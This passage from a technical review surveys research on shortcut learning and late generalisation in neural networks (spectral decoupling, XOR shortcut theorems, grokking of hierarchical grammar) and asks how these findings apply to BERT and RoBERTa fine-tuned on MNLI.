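They prove this happens under four conditions: the task has two answers, the loss is the usual cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, one feature is stronger than the other, and training couples the two features slightly. The proof also treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation for extremely wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Fine-tuned language models may not satisfy this assumption, so the same mechanism could operate in them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

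A small experiment shows why it matters whether a shortcut has exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line separated the groups, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. They then moved the groups slightly apart, so that horizontal position alone was just enough to separate them. The network ignored vertical position, and longer training, dropout, a weight penalty or a different training algorithm did not change this. Once the easier feature leaves no errors, little loss remains to make the network learn the other feature.

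They also tested larger networks on images, including one dataset where the task was again to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label on 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. After 1,000 epochs, ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. This is a harder case than word overlap in MNLI, however, because a quarter of the labels didn't match the digit. The digit's shape therefore predicted the label only 75% of the time, less often than colour, so using colour was the best strategy on the training data.

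Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores instead of large weights, so that a network can't become very confident from one feature alone. It raised test accuracy on the coloured digits to 68.4%, but the network retained the colour rule. On blank coloured images it still answered by colour, which was almost always misleading, and scored 9.4%, the same as after ordinary training. When a digit was visible, its shape usually outweighed the colour, as meaning outweighs the shortcut in the two-feature example.

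In a third test, networks learned to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images, less than 1%, showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 40.4% with ordinary training and 83.2% with a variant of spectral decoupling. The variant has four settings to tune, so part of the gain may depend on choosing them well.

### Learning XOR in the presence of a shortcut

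The theorems so far either cover only a few updates or treat the network as linear. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a nonlinear network over more updates, with two layers that are both trained. Each example is a list of d inputs, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the answer on its own, so the network has to learn the combination. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the correct answer except on a share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

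Their theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which λ shrinks faster than 1/log(d) as the number of inputs grows. It also sets conditions on the learning rate, the batch size, the width of the network and its starting weights. Training runs for about as many updates as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, the resulting network satisfies

accuracy on majority examples ≥ 1 − d^(−C),

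accuracy on minority examples ≤ d^(−C),

where C is a large constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0.

In the proof, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut's growth has a head start that increases with the number of inputs. The network soon answers most examples confidently, which shrinks the gradients. The shortcut weights then grow more slowly, while the XOR weights almost stop growing.

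The theorem doesn't cover what happens after that number of updates, or cases where the share of minority examples stays constant as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence on the constant-share case. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR at around update 500. The network eventually classified both kinds of example perfectly, even though other neurons kept the shortcut.

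They also work out an idealised case with a single neuron. Its shortcut contribution settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is ln 99 when 1% of the examples are exceptions, exactly as in the two-feature example. From that point, the XOR weights grow at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

This gives 0.40 for a minority share of 10%, 0.091 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the share slows the growth by a factor of about four to seven. In this model, rare exceptions delay the meaning feature but do not stop it, so a researcher who ends training too early could mistake the delay for a permanent failure.

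It's hard to say whether a real dataset is closer to the theorem or to the simulations, because the theorem's condition describes a limit and gives no threshold for a particular number of inputs. In one simulation with 100 inputs, a minority share of 10% was small enough for the shortcut to suppress XOR throughout the plotted run.

Every batch in this analysis contains new examples. Fine-tuning resembles this only in the first epoch, because later epochs repeat the same pairs. A network can lower its future loss by memorising an example only if it sees that example again, and memorised exceptions then contribute little to learning the general rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that repeated data would require different mathematical techniques, so their evidence for late learning applies better to longer training on new data than to more epochs on the same data.

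### Small networks that keep the shortcut

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the same questions in experiments, mostly with new examples in every batch. In one task, the correct answer depended on whether the number of −1s among ten inputs was even or odd. The shortcut was the same calculation on four other inputs, which gave the correct answer on 90% of the examples. The network learned the shortcut first and the correct rule much later.

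The network took longer to learn the correct rule when the shortcut was easier to learn or agreed with the correct rule more often. The delay changed little as agreement rose, until agreement passed a threshold and training time increased sharply. Even at 99% agreement, as in the two-feature example, the network eventually learned the correct rule perfectly.

The network also retained the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer to predict the shortcut's answer and found that the earlier layer still represented the shortcut well. When the shortcut was simpler than the correct rule, the original last layer's weights on it also stayed fairly stable. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut, mainly by shrinking those weights.

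With rules that a network can learn one part at a time, networks got better at the shortcut and the correct rule together, so the shortcut doesn't always come first. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, because if the first model has already learned part of the correct rule, the examples it gets wrong may not be the exceptions to the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues found that different neurons learned the shortcut and the correct rule, and the XOR simulations showed the same separation. However, in BERT the two share attention heads. The difference may come from the data. In both artificial tasks, the shortcut and the correct rule use different inputs, whereas word overlap and sentence meaning depend on the same words, so a network would benefit from computing some features once and using them for both.

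### Grokking and late learning of grammar

Power and colleagues introduced the term "grokking" in 2022, after seeing this kind of late generalisation on small, artificial calculation tasks. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues looked for something similar in grammar. They trained small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, from random weights.

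In one task, the network turns statements into questions, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause ("will"), whereas a linear shortcut moves the first auxiliary in the sentence ("can"). The two rules give the same result on all the training data but different results on the test sentences. In a second task, the network must change verbs to the right tense and make them agree with the subject rather than a nearer noun. In a third, it must close nested brackets in the right order.

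Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds per depth, for 300,000 updates on the two grammar tasks and 400,000 on brackets. If they stopped training when accuracy on ordinary examples was best, accuracy averaged less than 40% on the question test and less than 50% on the verb test. By the end of training, the best depth averaged a little under 90% on the question test and a little under 80% on the verb test.

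These results challenge earlier conclusions about transformers. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) found that transformers strongly preferred linear rules and suggested that their success with grammar came from very large training sets. Murty and colleagues attribute the linear preference partly to stopping training too early and partly to using networks with only one to three layers.

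Longer training did not always work. On the two grammar tasks, Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten runs at each depth ever passed 80% on the test sentences. Most runs did at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. The total size of the weights grew at every depth, so this growth could not be used to tell the networks that succeeded from those that failed. Networks at the most successful depth scored highest on a measure of how closely a network's calculations follow a tree structure.

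*Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites two 2023 studies in which transformers again tended to learn linear or counting-based rules rather than hierarchical ones. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes the late change as surprising and, like Murty and colleagues, trains its networks from scratch to exclude the effects of pretraining. Extended training can therefore produce the hierarchical rule but doesn't guarantee it.

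The cause must also differ from the one in the two-feature example. No training sentence in the question task contradicts the linear rule, so minority examples can't explain why networks abandon it. Something in the training process must eventually favour the hierarchical rule. This makes it harder to predict whether models would also abandon the word-overlap heuristic. The late switch to the hierarchical rule also seems to conflict with the pilot runs of Warstadt and colleagues on similarly ambiguous tasks, though those runs may have been too short to show a late change.

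The simpler patterns a model learns first are not always shortcuts. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences generated from trees. The networks first learned relationships between nearby items and then, level by level, those between more distant ones. BERT's later heads similarly build on its earlier ones, but in these transformers the early patterns were correct, so there was no shortcut to unlearn.

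### What carries over to fine-tuning

The table compares the settings by whether any training examples contradict or escape the shortcut and whether the network sees its training data repeatedly.

| Study | Exceptions in training | Data | After longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, noisy simple feature | Shortcut uninformative on 10% | Repeated | Shortcut remains, exceptions memorised |
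| Pezeshki and colleagues, points on a plane | None | Repeated | Shortcut remains |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | Share shrinks towards zero | New | Shortcut dominates for the period covered |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, simulations | Large enough constant share | New | Correct rule learned, shortcut kept |
| Qiu and colleagues | As few as 1% | Mostly new | Correct rule learned, shortcut kept |
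| Murty and colleagues | None | Repeated | Correct rule often learned at medium depth |

Fine-tuning on MNLI repeats data that contains a few exceptions to the shortcut, and none of these studies reproduces that combination exactly. The two-feature example still explains several of the MNLI results fairly well: the model learns the shortcut first, ordinary accuracy hardly changes, and rare examples drive slow improvement. *The Heuristic Core* notes that BERT's late improvement resembles grokking in its timing, but BERT's shared attention heads suggest a different mechanism.

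Pretraining is the biggest difference between the small networks and models like BERT and RoBERTa. Most of the small networks start from random weights and must learn the correct rule from the task itself. BERT and RoBERTa start with a lot of information about grammar, and *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* cites several studies in which pretraining gave models a preference for hierarchical rules. A meaning weight that is learned faster could explain why RoBERTa-base improved so much more than BERT-base on the same minority examples, but nobody has measured these learning speeds directly.

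The share of exceptions is also harder to define in real data. In the artificial tasks, the shortcut applies to every example. McCoy and colleagues found that only about 0.6% of MNLI pairs have a hypothesis made entirely from the premise's words, and that 11% of those contradict the shortcut. Exceptions are therefore fairly common among these pairs, and the equilibrium shortcut weight would be only ln(2,158/261), or about 2.1. A relatively weak meaning feature could outweigh that, but the model has few such pairs to learn it from.

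Training length and learning-rate schedule also differ. Six epochs on MNLI amount to about 73,600 updates, a quarter of the number Murty and colleagues used. Bandel and colleagues' learning rate falls to zero by the end of training, while the theoretical analysis of XOR uses a constant rate. If BERT-base is still in the slow phase when its learning rate reaches zero, it will appear to have stopped improving even though it could still learn from the minority examples.
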